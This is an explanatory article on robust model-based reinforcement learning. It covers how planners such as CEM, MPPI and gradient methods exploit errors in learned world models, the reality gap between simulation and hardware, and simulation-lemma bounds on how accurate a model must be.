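# Does robustness against a learned model carry over to the true environment?

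## What does it mean to be robust in a learned model and in the world?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving scores for the results. Because trial and error is slow, and can be dangerous on a physical machine, many systems first learn a model that predicts what the agent's surroundings will do next, and the agent practises or plans inside that model. To prepare the agent for bad conditions, an engineer can add an opponent that searches the model for the gusts, pushes or faults that would lower the agent's score most, so that the agent learns to withstand them. But every learned model is wrong somewhere, so an agent that withstands everything the opponent can do inside the model may still fail outside it.

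### Agents, models and planners

The standard description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It starts from a set of states (for a delivery drone: position, speed, battery charge) and a set of actions. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. Each step yields a reward r, which is a number, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every state. Its value is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

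$$J(\pi; P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \pi, P \,\right]$$

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards of successive steps, and E is the average over the runs that π can produce under P.

The true environment is the system in which the agent will finally act, and P denotes its dynamics. If engineers know P, they can search for good behaviour with classical planning methods, but usually they don't know it. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model-based alternative, in which engineers record what happens when the robot acts, fit a learned model, P̂, of the dynamics to the recordings, and plan in P̂. Many recent learned models, or world models, work from camera images. They compress each image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predict the next latent state instead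 of the next image.

A planner searches for the actions that score best in a model. One common planner is the cross-entropy method. The version that Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* samples 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model scores best, shifts its sampling towards those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The model is its only source of information about a candidate. The search can therefore find places where the model is "erroneously optimistic", which Ibarz and colleagues call model exploitation. The result may be an adversarial plan, one that the model predicts will reach the goal but that fails on execution. This still happens with current world models. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tried, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from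 the same search had solved.

One common precaution is to train an ensemble of models separately on the same data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are thin, so engineers treat the spread between predictions as a sign of model uncertainty. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure the largest distance between any two models' predictions and end a simulated run once that distance passes a threshold. However, models trained on the same data can share a mistake, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee that their predictions are correct.

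### Two max-min problems

The value J is an average, so a policy with a good average may still do very badly in some cases. Robust reinforcement learning instead scores a policy by its worst case. An adversary picks the disturbance w, from an allowed set, that lowers the agent's score most, and the agent looks for the policy that does best against that choice. The two play a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains whatever the agent loses.

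An agent that trains against an adversary inside its learned model solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in \widehat{W}}\ J(\pi; \widehat{P}, w)$$

where Ŵ is the set of disturbances that the designer has allowed in the model. What its owner would like it to solve is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in W}\ J(\pi; P, w)$$

where W is the set of disturbances that can really occur. For any fixed policy, the inner minimum is its robust value, in the model or in the true environment.

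One formula uses the dynamics P̂ and the other uses P, and the sets Ŵ and W need not match. If the reward is also learned, it can be wrong too. Better data can bring P̂ closer to P, but recordings from calm days contain nothing about wind, so the designer must choose Ŵ largely by judgement. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust agents, groups the many possible disturbances by whether they affect what the agent observes, the actions it sends, or the environment's dynamics and reward.

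Most papers treat the disturbance as part of the dynamics and write a single minimum over an uncertainty set, a collection of possible transition functions. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) writes it over all transition functions. Taken literally, that would let the adversary send the agent anywhere at any moment, and no policy could do much about it. In practice, designers keep the set small. They usually include every transition function within some distance of a central one, which is P̂ when the agent trains in a learned model. A wider set then protects against larger deviations from the model's predictions, but if those predictions are far off, the true dynamics may still lie outside the set. If the true dynamics lie inside it, formal guarantees are possible under further conditions.

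### Surviving the model's errors and surviving the weather

"Robust in the true environment" has two meanings in this literature, which are easy to confuse because their formulas look so alike.

When the true environment is fixed, the agent still doesn't know P. It has only a batch of recorded data and a model fitted to that data, and the adversary represents its uncertainty about P. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) lets the adversary choose any model that stays close to the best-fitting one on the recorded data. The data don't cover unvisited situations, so the adversary can make those as bad as possible, and the agent learns to avoid them. An agent that is robust in this sense can withstand errors in its model, but it hasn't been trained to handle changes in the environment, such as wind.

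The environment itself may vary instead. The drone's payload may be heavier than in training, a bearing may wear, or somebody may interfere with the machine on purpose. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024) aim for robustness to such changes in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*. Their adversary is a second network that distorts the learned model's predictions, and they test the resulting policies on simulated robots with altered mass, friction and motor noise. They call the *RAMBO-RL* approach similar to theirs and say that its aim is robustness to situations outside the data.

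A deployed machine needs to be robust both to disturbances and to errors in its learned model, and preparing for one doesn't provide the other. A 2026 experiment by Herremans and colleagues demonstrates this. They took a trained agent for a simulated robot arm and let it plan at run time against an adversary that nudges each predicted state towards a worse one. This made the agent more robust to changes in the arm when the ensemble check was on, but with the check off, it did worse than the original agent, which had no robust planning. The planner still protected against disturbances, but it was exploiting errors in the learned model.

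### An example with two routes

A drone can fly route A or route B. In the true environment, A scores 10 in calm weather and 2 in wind, while B scores 7 and 6. A's worst score is 2 and B's is 6, so B is the robust choice. The table compares these true scores with those in two models, each of which has one wrong number.

| | A, calm | A, wind | B, calm | B, wind | Robust choice | Its worst case in the model | Its true worst case |
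|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 2 | 7 | 6 | B | – | 6 |
| Model with a missed threat | 10 | **8** | 7 | 6 | A | 8 | 2 |
| Model with a false threat | 10 | 2 | 7 | **0** | A | 2 | 2 |

In the middle row, the model underestimates the effect of wind on A. The agent compares worst cases of 8 and 6, takes A, and gets 2 when there is wind. This is a missed threat, a danger that exists in the true environment but that the adversary could not find. It can also arise with a perfectly accurate model if the designer leaves wind out of Ŵ. The agent then compares 10 with 7 and again takes A. Correcting the model requires data from windy flights, but the omission from Ŵ can be fixed only if somebody thinks to include wind.

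In the bottom row the model is right about A and invents a crash on B, scored 0. This is a false threat, a danger that exists in the model and cannot occur outside it. One might expect such errors to cost only average performance, on the thought that an agent afraid of phantoms is merely too careful. Here the phantom drives the agent off the safe route and onto the fragile one, and its true worst case drops from 6 to 2. The average can suffer as well. If wind blows half the time, A averages 6 and B averages 6.5. (A has the better average only if wind blows less than three sevenths of the time.)

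A false threat is also the harder of the two mistakes to notice. One windy flight reveals the missed threat, because the drone scores 2 when the model predicted 8. With the false threat, a windy flight on A scores 2, as predicted. Only a flight on B would reveal the mistake, and the agent has no reason to fly B. So checking whether a policy performs as well in the true environment as its model predicted is a good test for missed threats on the chosen route but a poor one for false threats elsewhere.

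An error in the model does harm only if it changes the order of the options. If the model had invented the crash on A instead of B, the agent would still have chosen B. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its definition of model exploitation on this idea. Under that definition, two transition models are exploitable if some policy π has a higher value than another policy π′ under one model and a lower value under the other. The paper uses average values, while the two-route example shows the same reversal in worst-case values.

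### From evolved robots to extinguished fireballs

Roboticists ran into the problem in hand-written simulators well before learned models were common. In evolutionary robotics, a program breeds controllers over many generations and keeps those that score well, which is too slow to do on a physical robot. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey asked how well controllers bred in simulation would work on a real robot, a two-wheeled Khepera. Citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, they warned that careless simulation leads people to study problems that do not exist in the real world and to ignore problems that do. These two errors are close to false and missed threats.

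They evolved thirty controllers, some to avoid obstacles and some to seek light, in simulations with no noise, with the noise level measured on the robot, or with double that level. Then they ran the controllers on the Khepera robot and scored, out of ten, how well its behaviour matched the simulation. The average scores for obstacle avoidance were 6.2 without noise, 8 with measured noise and 6.8 with double noise. For light-seeking, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The scores are subjective, and each condition had only five controllers. The individual failures are more informative. One controller from the noiseless simulation circled the room forever by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and because the controller was blind on one side, the robot hit things.

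The opposite failure came from the double-noise simulation. One light-seeking controller worked almost perfectly there but was useless on the real robot, where it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. It had come to depend on the extra noise, which occasionally pushed the signals from both light sensors over a threshold at once and drove it forward. This suggests that adding more disturbance than the world contains is not always the cautious choice.

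Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996) studied the question with learned models. The task was to drive a cart quickly to a target position without dropping the pole balanced on it. Planning as though a model fitted to 50 data points were correct worked from 12 units away but failed from further out, because the best path in the model strayed far from the data. Schneider then accounted for the model's uncertainty by averaging over the outcomes possible under the model, with a huge penalty for dropping the pole. With this method, the cart started from 17 units away and never dropped the pole. It was very cautious at first but became faster as it gathered data, and its cost fell from 12,393 on the first trial to 6,270 on the third. Schneider concluded that whether a model "predicts its own ignorance" where it has no data matters at least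 as much as how well it predicts where it has plenty.

The best-known case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooter Doom. Monsters throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber fitted a world model to recordings of 10,000 rounds of random play and trained an agent entirely inside it. In early experiments, the agent found tricks that worked in the model but not in the actual game. It could move in ways that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some rounds, and when a fireball began to form, it could move to extinguish it.

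The model had a temperature setting that controlled how random its predictions were. At 0.10, the model's monsters failed to shoot whatever the agent did, so the model missed the threat entirely. The agent survived 2,086 steps on average in the model but 193 in the game, where random play lasted 210. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and agents sometimes died in it for no visible reason. Agents trained there averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. At 1.30, the score in the game fell back to 753. Some invented danger helped, probably because it made the model's loopholes unreliable, but too much left the agent little to learn from. Temperature adds this danger at random, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an adversary chooses the dangers to hurt the agent.

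### What stands in for the world

VizDoom, which Ha and Schmidhuber call the "actual environment", is itself a program. Schneider's cart, the robots in both papers by Herremans and colleagues, and the test environments of Tian and colleagues were also simulated. Of the experiments described so far, only the one with the Khepera ran the result on a physical robot.

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) write in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* that "the vast majority of RL researchers stick to experiments in simulation". They have good reasons to, since a simulator is cheap and lets them repeat the same gust a thousand times. But Ibarz and colleagues, who had worked both in simulation and in the real world, judged the popular simulated benchmarks considerably easier than their real equivalents because the benchmarks leave out delays, partial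 views of the scene and safety.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's average scores in the two. A policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap if it is insensitive to whatever the simulator gets wrong, which is why robustness is attractive. The survey also lists effects that simulators tend to omit, including wear, heat, turbulence that never repeats itself, and the drop in a battery's voltage under load, which reduces a joint's torque just when the robot moves fastest. An experiment that trains an agent in a learned model and tests it in a simulator measures how well the agent transfers from one piece of software to another. If both omit the voltage drop, the agent can pass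 every test and still make a real robot fall during a fast turn.

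## How does a planner come to choose plans that the model gets wrong?

Many recent world models are used to plan towards a goal image. An encoder turns the image into a latent state, and the model predicts the latent state in which each candidate plan would end. The distance between these two latent states is the plan's predicted cost. Its true cost is the distance between the goal and the state the plan reaches when executed. With costs, unlike rewards, lower is better.

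### Three ways to search

The cross-entropy method (CEM) keeps the best 30 of 300 candidate plans in each of its 30 iterations. In the version that Tian and colleagues studied, a plan has five blocks of five actions each, and CEM draws the candidates from a normal distribution over every number in the plan. After each iteration, it moves the centre of this distribution to the average of the 30 best candidates, called the elites, and sets the width to their spread. After the last iteration, it returns the centre as the plan.

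The search evaluates 9,000 candidates in all. What it returns is an average of good candidates, and not usually any one of them.

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, also draws candidates and shifts towards the good ones, but it weights them by their cost. A candidate with cost c gets a weight proportional to exp(−c/λ), where the temperature λ sets how sharply the planner favours the best. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses MPPI with λ = 0.5, so a candidate gets about 2.7 times the weight of one whose cost is 0.5 higher. Some versions of MPPI execute the weighted average of the candidates, and others execute a single sampled plan.

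A gradient-based planner computes how a small change in each action would change the predicted cost, then adjusts all the actions slightly in the direction that lowers it. To do this, it must trace the effect of each action through every later prediction. *GRASP*, by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, describes two difficulties with this. Over long plans, the gradients tend to explode or vanish. The training data also cover only a small part of the possible latent states, so a small push outside that part can make the model predict arrival at the goal. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) adds that the predicted cost, as a function of the actions, may have many poor local minima and flat regions. Sampling isn't always better, though. On Push-T, where a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a target pose, *GRASP* reports that CEM, a sampling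 method, solved 61.4% of problems and plain gradient descent 51.0% when the goal was 40 steps away. At 60 steps, CEM solved only 7.2% and gradient descent 16.4%.

### Why the cheapest plan tends to be an overrated one

For any candidate plan a,

$$c_{\text{predicted}}(a) = c_{\text{true}}(a) + \varepsilon(a)$$

where ε(a) is the model's error on that plan. A negative error makes the plan look better than it is. A candidate can therefore have a low predicted cost because it is good or because its error is strongly negative, and the planner has no way of telling which.

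Suppose that 300 candidate plans are equally good and that the model's errors in predicting their costs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and the lowest of 300 such draws lies about 2.9σ below the mean. If every plan has a true cost of 1 and σ is 0.1, the chosen plan will have a predicted cost of about 0.71. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Jia and colleagues use a simpler expression for the size of this error, σ√(2 ln N) for N candidates, which gives an upper bound of 3.4σ here.

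If the model's errors were independent, a larger search would do little extra harm, because the lowest of 9,000 draws lies about 3.8σ below the mean, not much further than the lowest of 300. But a neural network's errors usually vary smoothly, so plans that resemble an overrated plan tend to be overrated too. Once the model's errors have put some plans among the elites, CEM moves its distribution towards them and draws the next 300 candidates there. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) also describes the optimiser repeatedly concentrating on action sequences with favourable errors. This would make extra iterations more dangerous than extra candidates, which fits Tian and colleagues' results on a task called Wall. Tripling the candidates raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.45, not a significant gain, while doubling the iterations lowered it to 0.28.

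Executing an average of candidates instead of the single best-scoring one gives some protection against the model's errors. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared CEM, which executes an average, with NG, which executes the one candidate that the model scores best, on 24 Push-T problems. Both planners held each sampled action for five steps. CEM's plans had a median predicted cost of 0.075 and reached a median cost of 0.081. For NG, the figures were 0.132 and 0.535. In NG's plans, 35.4% of the five-step movements were outside the range of the training data, against 0.7% for CEM.

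Real candidates are not equally good, of course. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true costs. If the errors are independent of the true costs, the share of a predicted difference between two candidates that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

At the start of a search, the candidates are random and vary widely, so τ is large and the model's errors hardly matter. Later, the remaining candidates are similar and mostly decent, so their true costs are close together. The errors may not have shrunk as much, so the planner's choice depends increasingly on them. For this reason, *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) warns that a cost that ranks random plans well may still rank near-optimal ones poorly.

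Tian and colleagues measured the share directly on Wall by executing 50 candidates from the same CEM iteration. The share of a predicted difference that carried over to the true costs fell from 85% at iteration 10 to 44% at iteration 20. If the formula holds, the ratio of the variance of the true costs to that of the errors fell from 5.7 to 0.8, and from iteration 20 on CEM was selecting mostly on error.

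### Success that peaks and then falls

To see how this affects the plans, Tian and colleagues ran CEM on world models that other groups had released. They ran it with DINO-WM on 148 problems from Wall, in which an agent has to pass through a door into another room. They ran it with LeWM on 200 problems from Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and 200 from TwoRoom, which also has two rooms and a door. After each of the 30 iterations, they executed CEM's entire current plan in the simulator from the initial state.

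The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 over the search. On Wall, the success rate reached 0.56 after 11 iterations and then dropped to 0.39 by iteration 30, while the true cost rose. The success rate fell much less on the other two tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

Tian and colleagues define the adversarial rate as the share of final plans that fail, among the problems that some iteration had solved. The table gives this rate for each of their thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, with the number of failures and the number of problems in brackets. A dash marks a combination that they did not report.

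| Task | World model | Rate with CEM | Rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | – |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| Push-T | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | – |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | – |
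| Push-T | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | – |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | – |

The adversarial rate probably overstates the damage somewhat, because it gives a planner credit for a success at any of 30 iterations. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems (82%) in at least one iteration, but no single iteration solved more than 56%. So different problems were solvable at different iterations, and a plan close to succeeding could succeed or fail by chance. The fall in success rate from 0.56 to 0.39 doesn't depend on this way of counting, so it is the safer figure.

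DINO-WM appears at both the top and the bottom of the table with the same planner, CEM, so neither the planner nor the model's design is enough to cause adversarial plans. It also matters whether the model has an error that makes a plan look better for the task than it is.

### The error behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues traced that error on Wall to the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the position labels it moves only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. As a result, it predicts only half of the position change an action actually causes, and the adversarial plans exploit this with actions that are too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels cut CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5%, so the incorrect labels caused most of CEM's adversarial plans.

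The steepest decline in these experiments therefore comes from a defective data set, and we shouldn't expect it from every world model. But Tian and colleagues report no comparable defect for Cube or for Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, and CEM still lost 16% of the problems on Cube and 47% on Reacher.

One precaution against plans with oversized actions is to clip every action to the range of the training data. On Wall, this lowered the adversarial rate only from 52% to 37%. On TwoRoom, the rate fell from 7% to 1%, but success also fell from 0.77 to 0.70, so clipping seems to have ruled out useful plans too. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions were outside the range to begin with, the rate stayed at 16%. There, the model mispredicted combinations of ordinary actions.

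Another idea is to look for predicted futures that seem unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tried several such novelty scores on problems that CEM had already solved at an earlier iteration. They measured how often a score ranks a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, and the best of the other scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. These scores are low because CEM has already selected plans whose predicted end looks like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, the predicted end was as close to the training data as a real image is.

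### Earlier cases

Researchers had seen such plans before in models that predict physical measurements instead of latent states. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In one example, they trained a neural network on about half a million steps of a simulated three-valve chemical reactor running under conventional controllers. They then had a gradient-based planner use the network to plan an increase in the production rate from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly. On execution, the reactor strayed far from the predicted course and its pressure exceeded the limit. The model had plenty of data and only three controls to account for, but the conventional controllers had presumably never changed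 the valve settings so abruptly.

They also compared planners on simulated control tasks. On the cart-pole, which has one control, neither CEM nor the gradient-based optimiser Adam exploited the model. On the half-cheetah, a running body with six controlled joints, both did, Adam more than CEM. When Adam replanned at every step, its actions drove the simulator into unstable states, while CEM still earned an average return of 10,955. The models in that comparison were ensembles, so averaging over several networks was not enough to prevent Adam from exploiting them.

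Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, fitted models to 500 recorded episodes for each of five simulated systems and planned in them with CEM. On four of the systems, the agent did almost as well as when it planned with the simulator itself. On the fifth, a humanoid, every model failed, and the plans had the body floating in mid-air. The planner also visibly exploited the model on one of the successful tasks, catching a ball in a cup. In some plans the ball passed through the top of the cup, so a plan can contain an impossible event and still lead to acceptable behaviour.

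Lutter and colleagues also found that better prediction could come with worse planning. When they trained the models to predict longer sequences, the error on test recordings kept falling, but beyond a certain length the agent's reward dropped on two of the tasks. Test error is an average over situations in the recordings, but a planner can search outside them.

### Whether gradient-based planners are worse

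One might expect gradient-based planners to exploit a model more, since they follow its predictions directly. Using the equation for the predicted cost above, the direction in which such a planner changes its actions is

$$-\nabla c_{\text{predicted}}(a) = -\nabla c_{\text{true}}(a) - \nabla \varepsilon(a)$$

The first term improves the plan, while the second makes its error more negative, so that the plan looks better without improving. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition, with the sign of the error reversed, to explain their results with a simulated four-legged robot planning its way through a maze. They tracked a gradient-based planner from 720 saved states. In the first 10 planning steps, the distance to the goal when the plan was executed fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, so the last 80 steps gained nothing. The predicted distance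 kept falling, and the gap between the predicted and executed distances grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

A second test by Liu and colleagues shows that the model had some ability to rank plans. At 300 states, they used it to rank eight candidates, then executed all eight. When the candidates came from recordings, the model's top-ranked candidate was the best one 27% of the time, about twice the 12.5% expected by chance. When the candidates were the winners of eight separate gradient searches, this fell to 12%, about the same as chance. The searches had already used the model's information about which plans were better, so its ranking of the winners reflected only error.

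In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) used a small network to update the plan from the gradients on Push-T. Successes fell from 9 to 8 to 7 out of 16 as the number of updates allowed at a decision rose from 4 to 8 to 12. In one case, the extra updates lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3, but the planner failed a task that it had solved with fewer updates. Both losses occurred in a single scene, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

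There is also evidence that the type of planner matters little. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared a gradient-based planner, a sampling planner and a hybrid of the two by how far the predicted return exceeded the return the agent received. With plans of 10 steps, the excess was between 2.05 and 2.19 for every planner. The purely gradient-based planner had the largest excess with plans of 20 and 30 steps, but not by much, and the hybrid showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling did. According to the paper, an excess of this kind is expected because of how the estimate of future reward was fitted. All the planners share that estimate, and a shared error doesn't change the order of the plans.

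These results suggest that planning with gradients is riskier than sampling mainly when there are many actions to adjust and nothing keeps the plan close to the training data. Sampling planners can also choose plans that the model gets wrong, as the adversarial plans from CEM and MPPI show.

### Failures that are not exploitation

A planner can also choose a failing plan because its search never found a good one. Jia and colleagues distinguish search failures from scoring errors by having the model score a known solution to each problem. If the solution's predicted cost is lower than that of every candidate they compare it with, the search missed a plan that the model would have ranked above them. If a failing candidate's predicted cost is as low or lower, the scoring is at fault.

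On Push-T with DINO-WM, 29 of CEM's 34 failures were search failures, which fits the adversarial rate of 0% in the table. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, none of the 67 failures were search failures. Whenever the candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed there, its true cost was higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. A search four times as large lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, successes rose from 27 to 34 under the larger search, which could be chance.

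Jia and colleagues also degraded the model by storing its numbers with less precision, while keeping Push-T, its problems and the planner fixed. For DINO-WM, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% with six bits per number and 100% with three. This is the most direct support for the explanation in terms of errors, because only the model changed.

Their result for Wall, where 19 of CEM's 25 failures were search failures, seems to contradict that of Tian and colleagues. The two groups used different planner settings, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Both accounts can also be true of the same problem. CEM may settle on an overrated plan that stays on the wrong side of the wall, although the path through the door, which it never sampled, has an even lower predicted cost.

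Experiments by Yin and colleagues support the same conclusion. The standard CEM draws each of the five actions in a block independently, so they partly cancel out and the agent explores few long movements. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and repeated it for all five steps. With the model unchanged, DINO-WM's failures on Wall fell from 13 to 2 out of 150. Across nine combinations of model and task, at least 55% of the failures could be avoided this way. That figure includes any failures in which the old planner exploited the model and the new one did not, so it doesn't show how many were unrelated to exploitation.

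Some failures occur even with a perfect model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) planned five steps ahead with the simulator itself, and success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five to twenty steps away.

### What replanning hides

Most benchmarks let the agent observe where a plan has taken it and plan again. On Wall, Tian and colleagues found that CEM solves 88% of the problems with replanning, against 39% with a single search of 30 iterations. The standard replanning procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate. Its first plan already solves 54% of the problems, and the second adds the other 34 percentage points. Someone who saw only the 88% would have no reason to suspect that a longer search makes the plans worse.

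How much replanning can repair depends on the task. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues on two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, the standard CEM had failed in 179 of 600 episodes after its first plan and in 33 after its third. On Push-T with the model DDP-WM, failures fell only from 23 to 19 out of 150. An agent in the wrong room can walk back, but a badly pushed block may be harder to recover. Replanning can also make exploitation worse if each search starts from the previous solution, because the planner keeps optimising the same overrated plan. Boney and colleagues gave this as the reason replanning worsened exploitation on the half-cheetah.

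Replanning also introduces a different kind of mistake. A planner may look H steps ahead but execute only the first K before planning again. If it scores each plan by the predicted state at step H, it judges a state that the agent never reaches under that plan. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML workshop, 2026), Vesessook and Yang found that this mismatch can make a usable model look bad. Scoring the state at step K instead repaired performance on Push-T and TwoRoom. This change was not enough on Far Door, a deceptive version of TwoRoom, where the best planner with a single latent score succeeded 26.5% of the time. Planners that steered through intermediate waypoints succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time.

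The mismatch can explain failures only when the agent abandons a plan partway through. In their single-search experiments, Tian and colleagues had the agent execute each plan to the end, and they compared the predicted cost of the final state with its true cost. The decline on Wall must therefore have another cause.

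## How accurate must a model be before a planner can trust it?

A planner can exploit a model only where the model is wrong, so planning should be safe in a model that is accurate enough. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, uses the model's error to bound the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in the true environment.

### The simulation lemma

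If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, a policy's value is at most 1/(1−γ), which it reaches by receiving a reward of 1 at every step. Researchers call this number the effective horizon because it is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

The lemma measures the model's error by total variation distance, the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a drone is certain to stay level and the model gives it a 0.01 chance of crashing, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions, and let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward. Then, for every policy π and starting state s,

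$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \widehat{V}^{\pi}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where V is the policy's value in the true environment and V̂ its value in the model. The horizon enters the last term squared because there are about 1/(1−γ) steps at which the model can go wrong, and each mistake can cost up to 1/(1−γ) in later reward.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this classical form greatly exaggerates the gap when the horizon is long. Its proof misplaces another δ of the probability at every step. With δ = 0.01, all the probability is in the wrong place after 100 steps, and the proof goes on adding more. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the true and predicted distributions over states still overlap. At least a share 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps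 at least (1−δ)^t remains, which is 0.37 after 100 steps. When the model's rewards are correct, this gives

$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \widehat{V}^{\pi}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\bigl(1-\gamma(1-\delta)\bigr)}$$

| Effective horizon (= highest possible value) | Classical bound, δ = 0.01 | Tight bound, δ = 0.01 | Tight bound, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
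| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91 |

Nobody can improve on the tight bound without further assumptions, because some pairs of environment and model reach it. Suppose a drone in the true environment hovers forever and earns 1 at every step, while in the model it crashes with probability 0.01 per step and earns nothing afterwards. At a horizon of 100, its true value is 100 and its predicted value is about 63.4. If we swap the environment and the model, the model omits the crash risk and predicts 100 for a drone that will earn about 63.4 on average.

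The lemma compares one policy in two systems, but an agent also uses the model to choose the policy. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model falls short of the best policy in the true environment by at most twice the lemma's bound. For δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 100, that allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100, so the result guarantees almost nothing. Reducing the lemma's bound to 1 at this horizon requires a δ of about 0.0001, with the model that accurate for every state and action. Engineers usually cannot check this, since δ is a maximum over states that may not be in their data.

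Total variation is also a poor measure for models that predict exact positions and speeds. If such a model is off by a millimetre, it puts all its probability on a wrong state, and δ is 1. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the lemma that measures error as a distance between states. This version has to assume that small deviations don't grow much, specifically that γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, where L_f is the most by which one step of the dynamics can stretch a difference between two inputs, and L_π is the same for the policy. With γ = 0.99, L_f(1 + L_π) can be at most about 1.01. A balancing pole is a hard case, because it falls faster the further it leans, and the policy that catches it must react strongly to small changes.

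### The same bound for the worst case

For a robust agent, we need to compare two minima. For any two functions f and g of the disturbance w,

$$\left|\min_{w} f(w) - \min_{w} g(w)\right| \;\le\; \max_{w}\, \left|f(w) - g(w)\right|$$

To see why, call the right-hand side D and take the disturbance that is worst in the model. Under this disturbance, the policy's true score is at most D higher than its score in the model. The policy's minimum true score can't be higher than its true score under this disturbance, so it is at most D higher than the minimum score in the model. Swapping the model and the true environment proves the other direction.

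Now let f be the policy's true value under disturbance w and g its value in the model. If the model's error is at most δ under every disturbance the adversary may use, the policy's robust values in the model and the true environment differ by at most the simulation lemma's bound. The policy with the best robust value in the model then has a true robust value within twice that bound of the best achievable. The argument assumes the same set of disturbances in the model and the true environment, so it doesn't cover wind that the designer forgot to include.

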